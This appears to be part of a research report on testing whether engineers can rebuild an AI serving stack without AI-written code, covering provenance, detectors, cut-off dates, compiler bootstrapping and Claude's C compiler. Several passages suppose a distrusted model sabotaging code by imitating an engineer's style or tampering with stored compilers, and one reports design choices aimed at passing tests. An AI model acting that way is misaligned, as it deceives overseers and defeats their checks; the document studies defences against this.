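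Software suppliers also pass two other kinds of record to users. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their names, versions and suppliers. It would list Bun's Zig and Rust versions as the same component with two version numbers, and its standard entries would not show that a model had written the Rust version. Willison (2026) identified a component version by hand. He searched his installed copy of Claude Code for readable text and found "Bun v1.4.0", when the latest public release was 1.3.14. This supported Sumner's claim that Claude Code already contained the Rust port, but the evidence connecting the port with Claude came from Sumner's own account.

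A signed build record covers a later stage. The build system records which source code it compiled and with which tools, and adds a cryptographic signature so that others can detect changes to the record. An organiser can use it to confirm that the compiler on the team's machines came from a particular commit, but not to find out who or what wrote that commit.

An AI company could do better than any of this for its own code, because it controls its engineers' tools and can log each passage as a model inserts it. The logs wouldn't cover code written before the company began keeping them, or the open-source libraries its code depends on.

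### Projects that refuse AI-written code

An organiser could try to avoid the problem by building on software from projects that ban AI contributions. NetBSD, a free operating system, added such a rule in May 2024. According to *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), code from a large language model is "presumed to be tainted code", and developers may not commit it without written approval from the project's core group. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans For AI Tool Usage* (2026) still listed NetBSD among the projects that refuse such code in April 2026. The rule appears in a passage about licences, which suggests copyright was the main worry.

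Gentoo, a version of Linux, forbids contributions of "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI language tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) still allows it to distribute software whose own developers use AI, such as the Linux kernel. A Gentoo machine running Linux 7.3 will contain well over a thousand changes that their contributors labelled as AI-assisted, which the policy permits.

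In its guidelines, NetBSD goes further and tells developers to check with whoever wrote any outside code they bring in, but that person may not know whether AI was used or may not disclose it. Both bans also date from 2024, when programmers had been using AI coding assistants for several years, and neither project can have recorded AI use in code it accepted before anyone asked about it.

A project also can't easily catch someone who lies. In the debate over shortening the kernel's tag, *coding-assistants*, one developer wrote that contributors can simply deny having used a model, and that even when a submission looks obviously machine-written "there is no definite proof". Laurent Pinchart, the kernel developer who argued hardest for keeping disclosure, replied to this sort of objection that a rule still makes a project's expectations clear, even if some people cheat. That is a good argument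 for a ban. An organiser can reasonably expect less AI-written code in NetBSD than in a project that welcomes it, but can't assume that NetBSD has none.

### Detecting AI-written code afterwards

When records don't show whether AI wrote a piece of code, the code itself may contain evidence. One kind of detector is a classifier, a program that learns to separate samples of known human and AI origin. Another measures how predictable the text is to a language model, on the theory that models write more predictably than people do. Both methods have less evidence to use in code than in prose, because the programming language's grammar and the project's conventions determine so much of the code, and many teams run automatic formatters that remove personal habits of layout.

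The clues that remain can be easy to remove. During the Bun port, Claude began adding what Sumner calls suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the comments stopped within a few hours. A detector that relied on them would have missed everything Claude wrote afterwards. Human editing has a similar effect, because renaming variables, deleting comments and splitting up long functions changes much of what a detector measures. A detector's accuracy on fresh, unedited samples from one model may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a repository that people have worked on for years.

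Even a good detector makes many mistakes in a large stack. Suppose AI wrote 6,000 of a stack's 10,000 files, and a detector flags 90% of AI-written files and 5% of human-written ones (all these figures are invented). It flags 5,400 AI-written files and 200 human-written ones. The organiser excludes the flagged files and admits the other 4,400, of which 600 (14%) are AI-written.

The table varies the assumptions. In the second row, the detector flags 60% of AI-written files, because editing has made them harder to detect. In the third, the organiser has set the detector to flag more files, so it catches 99% of AI-written files but also flags 30% of human-written ones. The last row applies the original detector to a project whose ban has limited AI-written files to 500.

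| Invented case | Human files wrongly excluded | AI files wrongly admitted | AI share of admitted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 AI files, original detector | 200 | 600 | 14% |
| 6,000 AI files, after human editing | 200 | 2,400 | 39% |
| 6,000 AI files, more suspicious detector | 1,200 | 60 | 2% |
| 500 AI files, original detector | 475 | 50 | 0.6% |

The project with a ban appears to contain the least AI-produced code, although the detector is no more accurate there. It also has the highest rate of false alarms among flagged files. The detector flags 925 files, and slightly more than half are human work, so a contributor whose file it flagged would have good reason to object.

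These errors do less harm in a survey, because an analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total. If *s* is the true AI-written share, the flagged share in the first case is 0.9*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*). Setting this equal to the observed 56% gives the correct value, *s* = 60%. The *Science* study of code on GitHub needed only an accurate total like this. A rebuild test needs to establish which individual files are AI-written, and the correction doesn't identify the 600 that the detector missed.

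The calculation also assumes that the detector misses files at random. A company worried about sabotage can't assume that, because a model sabotaging the code might write the faulty file in the style of the engineer whose name is on the rest of the directory. Even one of the sixty wrongly admitted files could then defeat the purpose of the exclusion. Detectors are more useful for deciding which files to investigate first than for clearing files.

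### Parts of unknown origin

After these checks, the organiser will have some parts with a documented human origin, some known to be AI-produced, and probably many whose origin is unknown. If the company distrusts its models, it should exclude the unknown parts, though the team will then spend time replacing some sound human work. Admitting them is easier to defend when nobody suspects sabotage and the purpose is to see what engineers can do without AI-written code, as long as the company states how much it admitted.

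It is often best to report two results, one with the parts of unknown origin excluded and one with them admitted. One team can produce both if it starts without those parts. If it succeeds, it would almost certainly have succeeded with them too, so their origin no longer matters. If it gets stuck, the organiser notes how far it got and releases the parts one at a time, recording which ones the team needed. Starting with the parts and removing them later would spoil the test, because the engineers would remember what they had read. Suppose the invented team can't build its server until the organiser releases a numerical library that nobody can trace. The company can then report a failure without the library and a success with it, and it knows to investigate that library's file history next.

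## The strict version: no AI-produced tools or documents

The strict version excludes everything AI-produced, and a modern software stack has too many parts of unknown origin to investigate one by one. The organiser can avoid most of that work by putting only software and documents from before AI-written code became common on the team's machines. The organiser can also bootstrap the toolchain, which means building it step by step from a program small enough for a person to check every byte.

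A company can use a cut-off date to deal with source code and manuals when nobody recorded who wrote them. Compiled programs may not match the source code that supposedly produced them, so the company deals with those by bootstrapping. A bootstrapped compiler will still compile AI-written source, so the company also needs a rule about which source to use.

### Setting up the test

For the invented team and its server, the preparation could go like this:

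1. The company writes down the reference situation, most likely a loss of trust in everything its models have written. It also lists the layers it will leave unexamined, such as the processor.
2. It fixes the target: the model's weights, the prompts with their recorded answers, the speed the server must reach, and the exact GPUs.
3. For each layer above the unexamined ones, the organiser chooses a dated archive copy or a bootstrapped build. The organiser records its version and its checksum, a number computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.
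4. Someone outside the team installs everything on clean machines and runs a small known program on the target GPUs, such as one that multiplies two matrices. If that fails, there is no point in bringing in the team.
5. The organiser adds a library of archived manuals and printed books, and cuts the machines off from the internet.
6. The team works to a time limit, and the organiser logs everything it asks for and can't have.
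7. A second team of similar ability attempts the same task with the same old tools, but with an AI model to help.

The weights and the recorded answers are also AI products, but the company has to exempt them because they are what the team is trying to serve. Someone should still read the answers beforehand, because a recorded reply to a question about GPU programming would be AI-written documentation.

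### Choosing a cut-off date

GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, on 29 June 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Using only software from before Copilot avoids nearly all AI-written code, though perhaps not every line, because some programmers had used autocomplete based on neural networks since 2019. Moving the cutoff to ChatGPT's release admits another 17 months of software, including unrecorded Copilot suggestions.

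The better date depends on why the company wants to exclude AI-written code. If it fears sabotage, the extra 17 months add little risk, because the assistants of 2022 mostly completed lines and short functions and were hardly capable of planting a fault that would stay hidden for years. If it wants to claim that no AI helped at all, the earlier date is easier to defend. But a cut-off also excludes people's later work. The first FlashAttention paper came out in May 2022, so a team with the earlier date couldn't use that attention kernel and would have to remember the method or work it out again.

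The date on a file proves little, because Git, the version-control system most projects use, lets an author put any date on a commit. The organiser needs a copy that somebody else collected before the cut-off, and at least three public archives could supply one.

| Archive | What it holds | What the team would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Software Heritage | Source code and its development history from GitHub and many other sites, with the date of each collection visit | Compiled programs, and any changes between the last visit and the cut-off |
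| Debian's snapshot archive | Dated copies of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, as both source code and installable programs | Software that Debian never packaged |
| GitHub's Arctic Code Vault | The state of active public projects on 2 February 2020, on film in a disused mine in Svalbard | Project histories, large binary files, and everything from the 16 months before Copilot's preview |

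Debian's archive is the most useful of these because the team can install a working compiler directly from it. Software Heritage can fill gaps in the source code. The vault is a poor source for a working team, but it would be very hard to alter. None of the three is the natural place to get NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, which comes mostly as ready-made binaries. NVIDIA itself offers old versions for download, and the organiser should compare them with checksums from the time.

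Documents need the same care, because an old web page may have changed since it was published. NVIDIA announced version 11.8 of its toolkit in 2022, but the page now opens with a summary written by one of NVIDIA's language models. An organiser who relied on the 2022 date and saved today's copy would give the team a partly AI-written document.

### Which GPUs each date allows

The company's GPUs may limit the choice of date more than anything else, because a toolkit can compile directly only for the GPU generations it supports. The two generations that matter here are Hopper, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell.

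NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 11.8 New Features Revealed* describes version 11.8 as the first release to support Hopper. It came out on 3 October 2022, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Python 11.8.0 Release notes* (2022) and its *nsight compute history*, which lists versions of the company's GPU profiler and the toolkits they accompanied. The profiler for the next toolkit, CUDA 12.0, is dated 6 December 2022, so ChatGPT came out between the two releases. In a blog post of 31 January 2025, NVIDIA calls CUDA 12.8 the first version to support Blackwell across its compilers, libraries and developer tools.

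For the earlier cut-off, NVIDIA's *Nsight Visual Studio Code Edition Release History* lists a release of 25 May 2021 alongside CUDA 11.3 Update 1. That toolkit supports the Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and came before Hopper.

| Cut-off | CUDA toolkit | Newest data-centre GPUs with direct support |
|---|---|---|
| Before Copilot's preview (June 2021) | 11.3 Update 1 | Ampere |
| Before ChatGPT (November 2022) | 11.8 | Hopper, with some features missing |
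| No cut-off, January 2025 | 12.8 | Blackwell |

The missing Hopper features would affect the invented team's attention kernel. NVIDIA's release notes for CUDA 11.8 list new Hopper kernels in cuBLAS, the company's library for matrix arithmetic, and support for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers, so the team could do the largest part of the model's arithmetic fast by calling the library. But the attention kernel would be custom code. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 12.0 Released for General Availability*, custom code could target Hopper's own features and instructions from version 12.0, which the team would miss by six days.

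If the company's machines have Blackwell GPUs, neither cut-off gives the team a compiler that can produce code for them directly. However, a CUDA compiler can store a kernel as PTX, an intermediate code that the GPU's driver translates for the installed GPU when the program starts. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide*, an older program may be compatible with Blackwell if it contains PTX. Kernels that took this route couldn't use Blackwell's new features, such as the 4-bit matrix multiplication added to cuBLAS in version 12.8. Moving the cut-off forward by a week to admit CUDA 12.0 wouldn't help much, because NVIDIA says that kernels compiled for Hopper's special features run only on Hopper, even if they are stored as PTX.

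The workaround also needs a driver from after the cut-off. CUDA 11.8 came with Linux driver 520.61, and NVIDIA's release notes list driver 570.26 or later for CUDA 12.8. NVIDIA designs new drivers to run programs from old toolkits, so the combination should work. But the new driver translates PTX with its own compiler, so the team would rely on a compiler from 2025 to produce the final instructions for every kernel. NVIDIA doesn't publish that compiler's source code, so the organiser can't check who or what wrote it.

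Installing CUDA 12.8 on an otherwise old machine is also a problem, because NVIDIA dropped support in that version for Debian 11, the current stable release when ChatGPT came out. An exception for the toolkit would thus tend to require one for the operating system, which would let in thousands more packages. Old toolkits can also fail on newer hardware. One user in *Compatibility of older CUDA versions with RTX 5090 (Blackwell)*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, reported that code depending on CUDA 11.3 or older often fails to build or run on the H100. This is one person's experience, but it fits the release dates.

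### Telling old tools from weak engineers

A team might fail a test with a cut-off because its engineers don't understand the system or because nobody could have met the target with the tools allowed, and the results can look the same. Suppose the server must produce 100 tokens a second for each user on Blackwell GPUs, and the team's server gives correct answers at 25 (these figures are invented). The company could easily conclude that its engineers can't write fast kernels without AI, even if nobody could have reached 100 with those tools.

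The second team has the same tools plus an AI model, so its result helps show how much the lack of AI help held the first team back. If it reaches 30 tokens a second, AI help recovered only 5 of the missing 75, and the old tools are the most likely reason for most of the rest. If it reaches 95, the first team fell short largely because it lacked AI help. Two teams can differ by luck or talent, so only a large gap between a single pair would be good evidence. The comparison also roughly doubles the staff cost.

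An easier precaution is to match the target to the tools. With a pre-ChatGPT cut-off, the company could run the test on H100s and set the required speed from what engineers achieved on them in 2022. A pass would show that its people can build a server, but not that they can build one for the GPUs in its data centre. The gap between the test and the company's current systems will also widen, because CUDA keeps changing and the cut-off can't move forward without admitting AI-written code. NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive* has already reached version 13.5.

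### From 357 bytes to GCC

An archived compiler may be old enough and still be unsafe, because the distrusted model could have altered the executable file if it had access to the company's storage. The company could rebuild the compiler from clean source code, but that also takes a compiler. *live-bootstrap* (Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux, 2021) points out that nearly every C compiler is itself a C program.

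Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in 1984 that a tampered compiler can recognise when it is compiling a new version of itself and insert the tampering again. The tampering survives even if the source code is clean, so deleting every line that the model wrote would not remove it.

Linux distributions usually start from a collection of ready-made programs that people simply trust. Guix is a distribution whose developers want to build everything from source. Its ready-made programs once took up about 250 MB, and the Guix manual calls inspecting them "next to impossible". Guix halved that total in 2019. In January 2021, *wip-full-source-bootstrap* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2021) announced a first working build that started from a 357-byte program. Two years later, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023), written by the same developer under a nickname, reported that the build had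 become part of the main version of Guix. More than 22,000 packages now descend from that program.

The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal (base-16) digits and writes the byte that each pair represents, ignoring comments. A program written for hex0 is therefore machine code with notes beside it. In an example from *parts.rst*, which documents the stages of live-bootstrap (Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues, 2021), the digits `39D3` make the processor compare two numbers. The next line, `74 14`, makes it jump 20 bytes ahead if they are equal. The programmer had to count those 20 bytes by hand and would have to count again after inserting anything between the jump and its destination.

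Programmers use each stage to write the next, and each removes some of this drudgery. With hex1, they can mark the destination of a jump with a single letter and leave the counting to the program. With hex2, the marks can be whole words. M0 lets them name instructions, so they can write `cmp_ebx,edx` instead of `39D3`. They can then use M0 to write a small C compiler.

| Stage | What it adds | What a person can inspect |
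|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns digits into bytes | All 357 bytes, against the processor's manual |
| hex1 and hex2 | Work out the lengths of jumps | Machine code with comments |
| M0 | Names for instructions | Machine code with labels |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of the C language | A compiler in M0's simple assembly language |
| M2-Planet | Compiles more of C, for several kinds of processor | A compiler in simple C |
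| Mes and MesCC | An interpreter for the language Scheme, and a C compiler that runs on it | About 5,000 lines of simple C for the interpreter, and the compiler's Scheme code |
| TinyCC | Compiles nearly all of standard C | The source of a small general-purpose compiler, with patches |
| GCC 2.95.3, then 4.9.4 | Compile C and C++ for real systems | Source code too long for a small team to read closely |

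The seed is simple enough to check without trusting anyone's copy of it. A standard Unix command can do nearly the same job in one line. For *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, an independent reviewer generated a replacement in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands, and confirmed that it turned hex0's source into an identical file. Later programs are longer and harder to read, and checking GCC by reading it is not realistic. However, GCC 2.95.3 dates from 2001 and 4.9.4 from 2016, so no coding model can have contributed to their source.

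live-bootstrap builds a similar chain and starts even lower, with a tiny operating-system kernel written in hex0. It later switches to Fiwix, a simplified relative of an early Linux kernel, and finally to Linux. A commenter in *C-compiler to compile TCC for live-bootstrap* (2025) counted 181 steps. Many of them are there because the project refuses files that another program generated, even when they come with the official source. Perl, for example, ships with files that an earlier Perl produced. live-bootstrap therefore begins with the Perl 5 release that has the fewest such files, replaces the two remaining scripts by hand, and builds four more versions in turn, each with the one before.

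The project's stated aim is source code that is "human-auditable, and wherever possible, human-written". Its ban on generated files goes further than the strict version does, since most of the programs that produced those files had nothing to do with AI. The wording of the aim is looser in one way, because a person can audit code that a model wrote. The current instructions also use a parser generator released in January 2024, after both cut-off dates. Nothing suggests that AI wrote any of it, but an organiser who wants to combine bootstrapping with a cut-off needs an older copy of the project. Nieuwenhuizen's build of January 2021 was early enough for either date.

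### What the chain leaves out

Guix's chain is less complete than its 357-byte seed suggests. Guix runs the early steps with a ready-made program of about 25 MiB, and Janneke lists the Linux kernel as work still to be done. live-bootstrap handles the kernel, but someone must first prepare the disks on another computer, which Štikonas and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

The software also depends on the firmware that starts the machine. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, anton (2024), suggests in *Practicalities* replacing that firmware with coreboot, an open-source alternative, which works on only some hardware and would need a trustworthy build of its own. Another reader, paulj (2024), notes in *Very cool* that this would still leave the processor, at least until people can make chips at home. He also warns that very old software is itself dangerous. An isolated test machine reduces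 that risk, but a company that had to run its rebuilt server on the open internet would be exposed to every security hole that people have since fixed.

GPU software is the largest omission for an AI company. live-bootstrap excludes all software without a free licence, which rules out the CUDA toolkit. With CUDA 11.7, NVIDIA began publishing the source of the part of its driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel, but the rest, including the compiler that translates PTX, arrives as a binary. After 181 steps, the invented team would have a C compiler that it could trace back to hex0, but it would still have to install NVIDIA's binaries to use the GPU. It could instead run the model on ordinary processors, which may be tolerable for a small model but not for one that the company sells.

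New hardware causes problems even when everything is open source. According to Janneke, GCC first supported RISC-V, a newer family of processors, in version 7.5.0. Building that version requires a C++ compiler, which the early stages don't have, so developers had to add RISC-V support to the much older GCC 4.6.5. Like the team with a cut-off date, they had trusted tools that had never supported the processor.

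### How far down must exclusion go?

Even a pre-Copilot cut-off doesn't exclude all machine learning. LLVM is a widely used collection of compiler components, and part of NVIDIA's own compiler is based on it. In January 2021, Google engineers described MLGO, a system that lets a small neural network make some of LLVM's decisions. One is whether to inline a function, which means copying its code into the place where the program calls it. Inlining saves the time of a call but can make the program longer, so a compiler has to guess when it is worthwhile. MLGO's network learned by trial and error which choices made programs smaller.

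A compiler with MLGO switched on runs a neural network every time the team compiles code, which a literal reading of the rule forbids as live assistance. This is easy to avoid, because LLVM uses hand-written rules for inlining by default and the organiser only has to confirm that nobody changed the setting. The help would also be minor, because inlining is supposed to change a program's size and speed but not its results, and the team would learn nothing from the network about how to write a server. However, *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, warns that failures of such systems are hard to debug because the rules the network has learned are not visible.

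AI has also helped design chips. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, to decide where the large blocks of a circuit should go on a chip. Google published the method in June 2021, weeks before Copilot's preview, and has used it for several generations of its TPUs, the processors it uses to train its own models. Researchers still dispute how well the method works. Tschand and colleagues report that such systems have sometimes matched or beaten experienced designers, but that limited transparency has kept other researchers from trusting and building on the results.

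AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each result automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google reported that it had sped up a kernel used in training Gemini models and simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU. This goes further than AlphaChip, which arranges a circuit that engineers have already designed, because AlphaEvolve changed the description of the circuit itself. An engineer can check such a change by testing whether the old and new circuits always give the same output, but a company that distrusts AI would at least want to know that somebody had done so.

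These cases invite a regress argument against the whole idea of a strict test:

1. If a tool is suspect, everything made with it is suspect too, because the tool could have passed on a fault.
2. People make every tool with other tools. A compiler comes out of an earlier compiler, and engineers design a chip with software that runs on an earlier chip.
3. AI has helped to make compilers, kernels and chips.
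4. Anyone who excludes suspect tools must therefore keep going, through the compiler and the processor to the machines in the chip factory.
5. No team can work without all of these, so a strict test is impossible, and any test with that name has merely stopped looking somewhere.

The argument leaves out the fact that a model can't have tampered with anything finished before it existed. Tracing a tool's ancestry means going back in time, so for old software on old hardware, the regress ends at the first tool that predates the suspect models. GCC 2.95.3, for example, has a long line of ancestors, all older than any coding model. MLGO and AlphaChip are a problem under a rule against all machine learning, but hardly under one based on distrust, because neither system had any representation of the software that would later depend on it.

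The regress is a real difficulty for new hardware, so the test has to stop at a boundary that the company declares in advance. That boundary isn't arbitrary if the reference situation justifies it. A company that had lost trust in its coding agents would throw out their code but keep using its GPUs, because without them it would have no AI business. The boundary should lie below every layer that the distrusted models could have altered. If a company only buys NVIDIA's chips and has never given its agents access to the driver, the driver is a defensible place to stop. Google couldn't defend stopping at a TPU whose circuits its own models had revised.

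Declaring a boundary can't rule out a fault beneath it. The company should still publish the boundary with the result, for example "rebuilt from GCC upwards on H100s, with NVIDIA's driver 520.61 taken on trust", so that a sceptic can object to the driver in particular. The regress argument, by contrast, counts equally against a test that trusts only the processor and a test that trusts an AI-written compiler, although the first excludes far more. That is a good reason not to accept the argument as a verdict on strict tests in general.

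### What a strict test would take today

A company could run a strict test now if it accepted some limits. The most practical setup would use the pre-ChatGPT cut-off, a Debian system from November 2022, CUDA 11.8, and H100s with the driver of that time. The processor, the firmware and NVIDIA's binaries would lie below the boundary. The model would have to fit on those GPUs in a number format they handle well. Bootstrapping the C compiler is worthwhile only if the company has reason to think that someone or something altered its archived copies. For most companies, downloading fresh copies from outside and comparing checksums would be enough.

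Nobody has published how much work such a test takes. The closest evidence is Guix's bootstrapping work, which took years. More than two years passed between the first working build and its release in the main version, and Janneke recalls that the community had two people at the start and about 100 in its chat channel six years later. Most of that effort went into inventing the chain. A company can reuse the published scripts, so its engineers would spend their time reading the early stages and fixing whatever failed on their machines.

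An invented budget shows the rough proportions. Six engineers working for three months come to 18 person-months, and a second team with AI help adds another 18. Two people might need two months to assemble the archive and try out the tools, bringing the total to 40. If two more engineers spent six months bootstrapping and reviewing the compiler, the total would rise to 52.

The company also has to keep suitable GPUs. If it has replaced its H100s with Blackwell machines, it would need to keep some H100s or rent them, and keep the matching drivers and operating system in working order. NVIDIA does eventually drop support for old GPUs. With CUDA 12.8, it announced that its next major version would no longer compile for Volta, two generations before the A100, or for anything older. The archived toolkit would still work on the archived machine, but when a part failed, the company would have to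 find a replacement of the same age.

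## The tool-permitted version: AI-written compilers and libraries allowed

A cut-off date might force the invented team to rebuild its server with a CUDA toolkit from 2022, on GPUs the company no longer buys. The tool-permitted version lets the team use any AI-produced tool or library that existed before the test, so it can install the current toolkit on the current GPUs, and the organiser doesn't have to find out who wrote each part. It still bans live AI assistance and AI-written documents.

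The argument for allowing the tools is that a saved compiler is an ordinary program that keeps working when every model is off. Because this version excludes AI-written documents, it suits a company that wants to know what its engineers understand.

The main problem is that a tool can contain the very thing the team is supposed to rebuild.

### When the library does the work

How much of the server the team has to write depends on what the AI-written library already does. In this invented sequence, each library includes everything in the one above it.

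| What the AI-written library does | What the team still has to write |
|---|---|
| Multiplies matrices | Kernels for attention and the other operations, the model's layers, the splitting of text into tokens, the storage of intermediate results, the grouping of requests, the choice of each next token, and the network connection |
| Supplies a kernel for every operation in the model | All of that except the kernels |
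| Loads the weights and returns probabilities for the next token | Splitting, storage, grouping, token choice and the network connection |
| Stores intermediate results and groups requests | Splitting, token choice and the network connection |
| Runs as a complete serving engine | A settings file and a command to start it |

The agent-written VibeTensor would put the team near the second row. The last row is realistic too, because open-source engines such as vLLM already do all of these jobs, and a company's agents could write another. With such an engine, the team would pass in an afternoon by installing it. That pass would be just as meaningless if people had written the engine, so a rule about who wrote the tools can't prevent it.

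The middle rows are harder to judge. A team with the third library doesn't need to know how attention works, but it does need to know how to keep hundreds of conversations in memory without running out. The rebuild is therefore a serious test of memory management, but it is pointless for a company that is worried about kernels.

### Which tools to admit

It is better to restrict AI-written code by layer than by size, allowing every layer of the stack below the server and nothing at or above it. A size limit would not work, because a compiler can have 100,000 lines and do none of the server's jobs, while a crude but complete server might take a few hundred. The layer rule has gaps, though. A library from a lower layer may also group requests, which is one of the server's jobs, and some tools belong to no layer, such as a program that prints a skeleton server for engineers to fill in.

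The rule therefore has to refer to the server's jobs. Before the test, the company lists the jobs that the team must show it can do, such as storing intermediate results and grouping requests. The organiser then admits an AI-produced tool if it meets three conditions:

1. The tool would still be available and trusted in the reference situation.
2. It does none of the listed jobs, and it neither contains nor generates code that does them.
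3. It tells the team no more about those jobs than someone needs to know to run it.

The second condition has to cover human-written tools as well, or the team could install vLLM. The organiser can quickly check a tool by asking whether people building something unrelated would want it. Weather forecasters want compilers and fast matrix multiplication, but hardly anyone outside language-model serving wants a library that stores attention results in blocks of 16 tokens.

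The second condition puts the team in the position a rebuild test is meant for, where no substitute exists or the available ones aren't good enough. A reasonable objection is that a company that had lost its server in a real outage would install any engine it could find, and under the situation definition, a test should leave in place whatever the emergency would leave. The objection is right if the company wants to know how quickly it could restore service. In that case, the company should allow the engine, time the installation and call the exercise a recovery drill.

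### What calculators do to an exam

Mathematics examiners have long dealt with tools that do part of the work. Suppose an exam asks pupils to solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. A pupil with a basic calculator still has to know a method, such as finding two numbers that add to 5 and multiply to 6. If her calculator can do algebra, it prints 2 and 3, and the question tests only whether she can type in an equation. The matrix library is like the basic calculator, and the serving engine is like the one that does algebra.

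Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics. Pupils who had used calculators in lessons improved at both routine operations and problem-solving when the tests also allowed calculators. When the tests did not, the results were mixed, although calculator use had not held back the pupils' skills. A score from a test with calculators reflects what the pupil and the calculator can do together, and it may not predict what the pupil can do alone.

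Engineers who work with AI-written libraries every day could likewise do well in the tool-permitted version and unevenly in the strict one. The reassuring part of Ellington's finding may not apply to them, because schools generally keep teaching arithmetic to pupils who own calculators, whereas an engineer whose agents write all the kernels may never practise writing one.

### Claude's C compiler

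The best-documented AI-written tool of this kind is a C compiler that Anthropic announced on 5 February 2026 (Willison 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how he set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write it in Rust. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by creating a file the others could see, merged its changes, and started again in a fresh session. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had produced about 100,000 lines. They had no internet access, and the compiler depends only on Rust's standard library. Carlini specified parts of the design and spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that guided the agents.

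He reports that the compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and can compile the game Doom.

The agents had an existing compiler, GCC, to compare against. It became essential when they reached the Linux kernel, because the only test was whether the kernel booted, and all 16 agents kept fixing the same bug and overwriting one another's work. Carlini solved this by compiling a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If that kernel worked, the remaining bugs lay in files other than the ones Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, an agent recompiled some of the suspect files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then work on different files.

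GCC was also part of the finished system. An x86 machine starts Linux with 16-bit code that has to fit in 32 KB. Claude's compiler turned out more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that code. Carlini describes the Claude compiler's own assembler and linker as still somewhat buggy, and he used GCC's for the demonstration video. The project's README, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, nevertheless claims that the compiler needs no external toolchain.

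*CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) describes a less successful independent trial, a build of Linux 6.9 in which GCC handled the 16-bit code and the assembly files. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The post attributes these errors to faulty tables in the compiler's output. Carlini's kernel did boot, so the two builds may have used different settings or compiler versions.

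In the same trial, SQLite built with the AI-written compiler gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a set of queries, compared with 10.3 seconds when built with GCC without optimisation. One query accounted for nearly all of the longer time. harshanu.space attributes the delay to needless copying between the processor and memory, repeated about a billion times. That can't be the whole explanation, because the GCC build finished the query in 0.047 seconds, and no ordinary processor core could repeat anything a billion times that quickly, so the two builds must have done different amounts of work. Perhaps a compiler fault led SQLite to choose a very slow method that still found the right rows. A test that checks only the answers would miss such a fault.

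In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the LLVM collection of compiler components, reviewed the source code and recognised much of LLVM's design in Claude's work. He called it a "competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, and saw nothing new in it. Several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C in general, so he doubted that the compiler would work well on programs unlike those in its test suite. He also left open who will maintain such software.

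### What tests and error messages teach

With tests and a reference compiler, the agents could tell what to fix next without asking Carlini. People also learn from tests, but a careless organiser might admit an AI-written test suite as just another tool because it is a program. Suppose one test has a conversation of exactly 16 tokens, and the right answer is one block. An engineer who has written `tokens // 16 + 1` discovers her mistake and also learns that the old server stored tokens in blocks of 16. An error message such as "Free the blocks before cancelling the request" can likewise reveal a design rule that she would otherwise have had to work out.

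Under the third condition, the organiser should exclude AI-written tests of the listed jobs. The recorded prompts and answers can stay, because they define success for the whole server without showing how to achieve it. Short error messages can also stay if the organiser logs them, but a message with a paragraph of explanation counts as a document.

A team can also learn less about its mistakes from an AI-written compiler than from the one it replaces. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that Claude's compiler accepts many programs that break the rules of C, such as programs that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same name twice in one place. The blog suggests that this is because the model learned from published code, which rarely contains such errors. GCC would have reported them, but a team with only Claude's compiler would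 find some of its errors much later, when the server misbehaved.

### What the team could repair

If an AI-written compiler breaks during a rebuild, the team has to repair it without a model or find a way around the fault. The best evidence about repairs to Claude's compiler comes from Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs. In earlier trials with two of these tools, the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 random programs from each tool revealed no further errors.

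One of his shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The number is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so the program stores it as an unsigned one. A compiler that mistakenly treats it as signed will read it as −937,475,291 and get a negative answer. Most of the 11 bugs involved similar mistakes about signs and sizes, and an engineer who knew C well could probably understand them.

But a model made all the repairs. Regehr doesn't program in Rust, and on whether the fixes were good beyond seeming to work, he wrote, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." His results show that the compiler is close to handling ordinary C correctly, but they give no evidence that a person could have made the same repairs.

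The Shape of Code is more encouraging on that point. Its author, Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers, spent a few hours with the source and found it surprisingly well organised, but he also describes long chains of functions that call other functions before anything happens. Each of the 32 source directories has a README, and together these run to roughly 18,000 lines, an average of 560 each. The tool-permitted version removes all of them, along with the AI-written comments, although there were few of those in the parser and the code generators.

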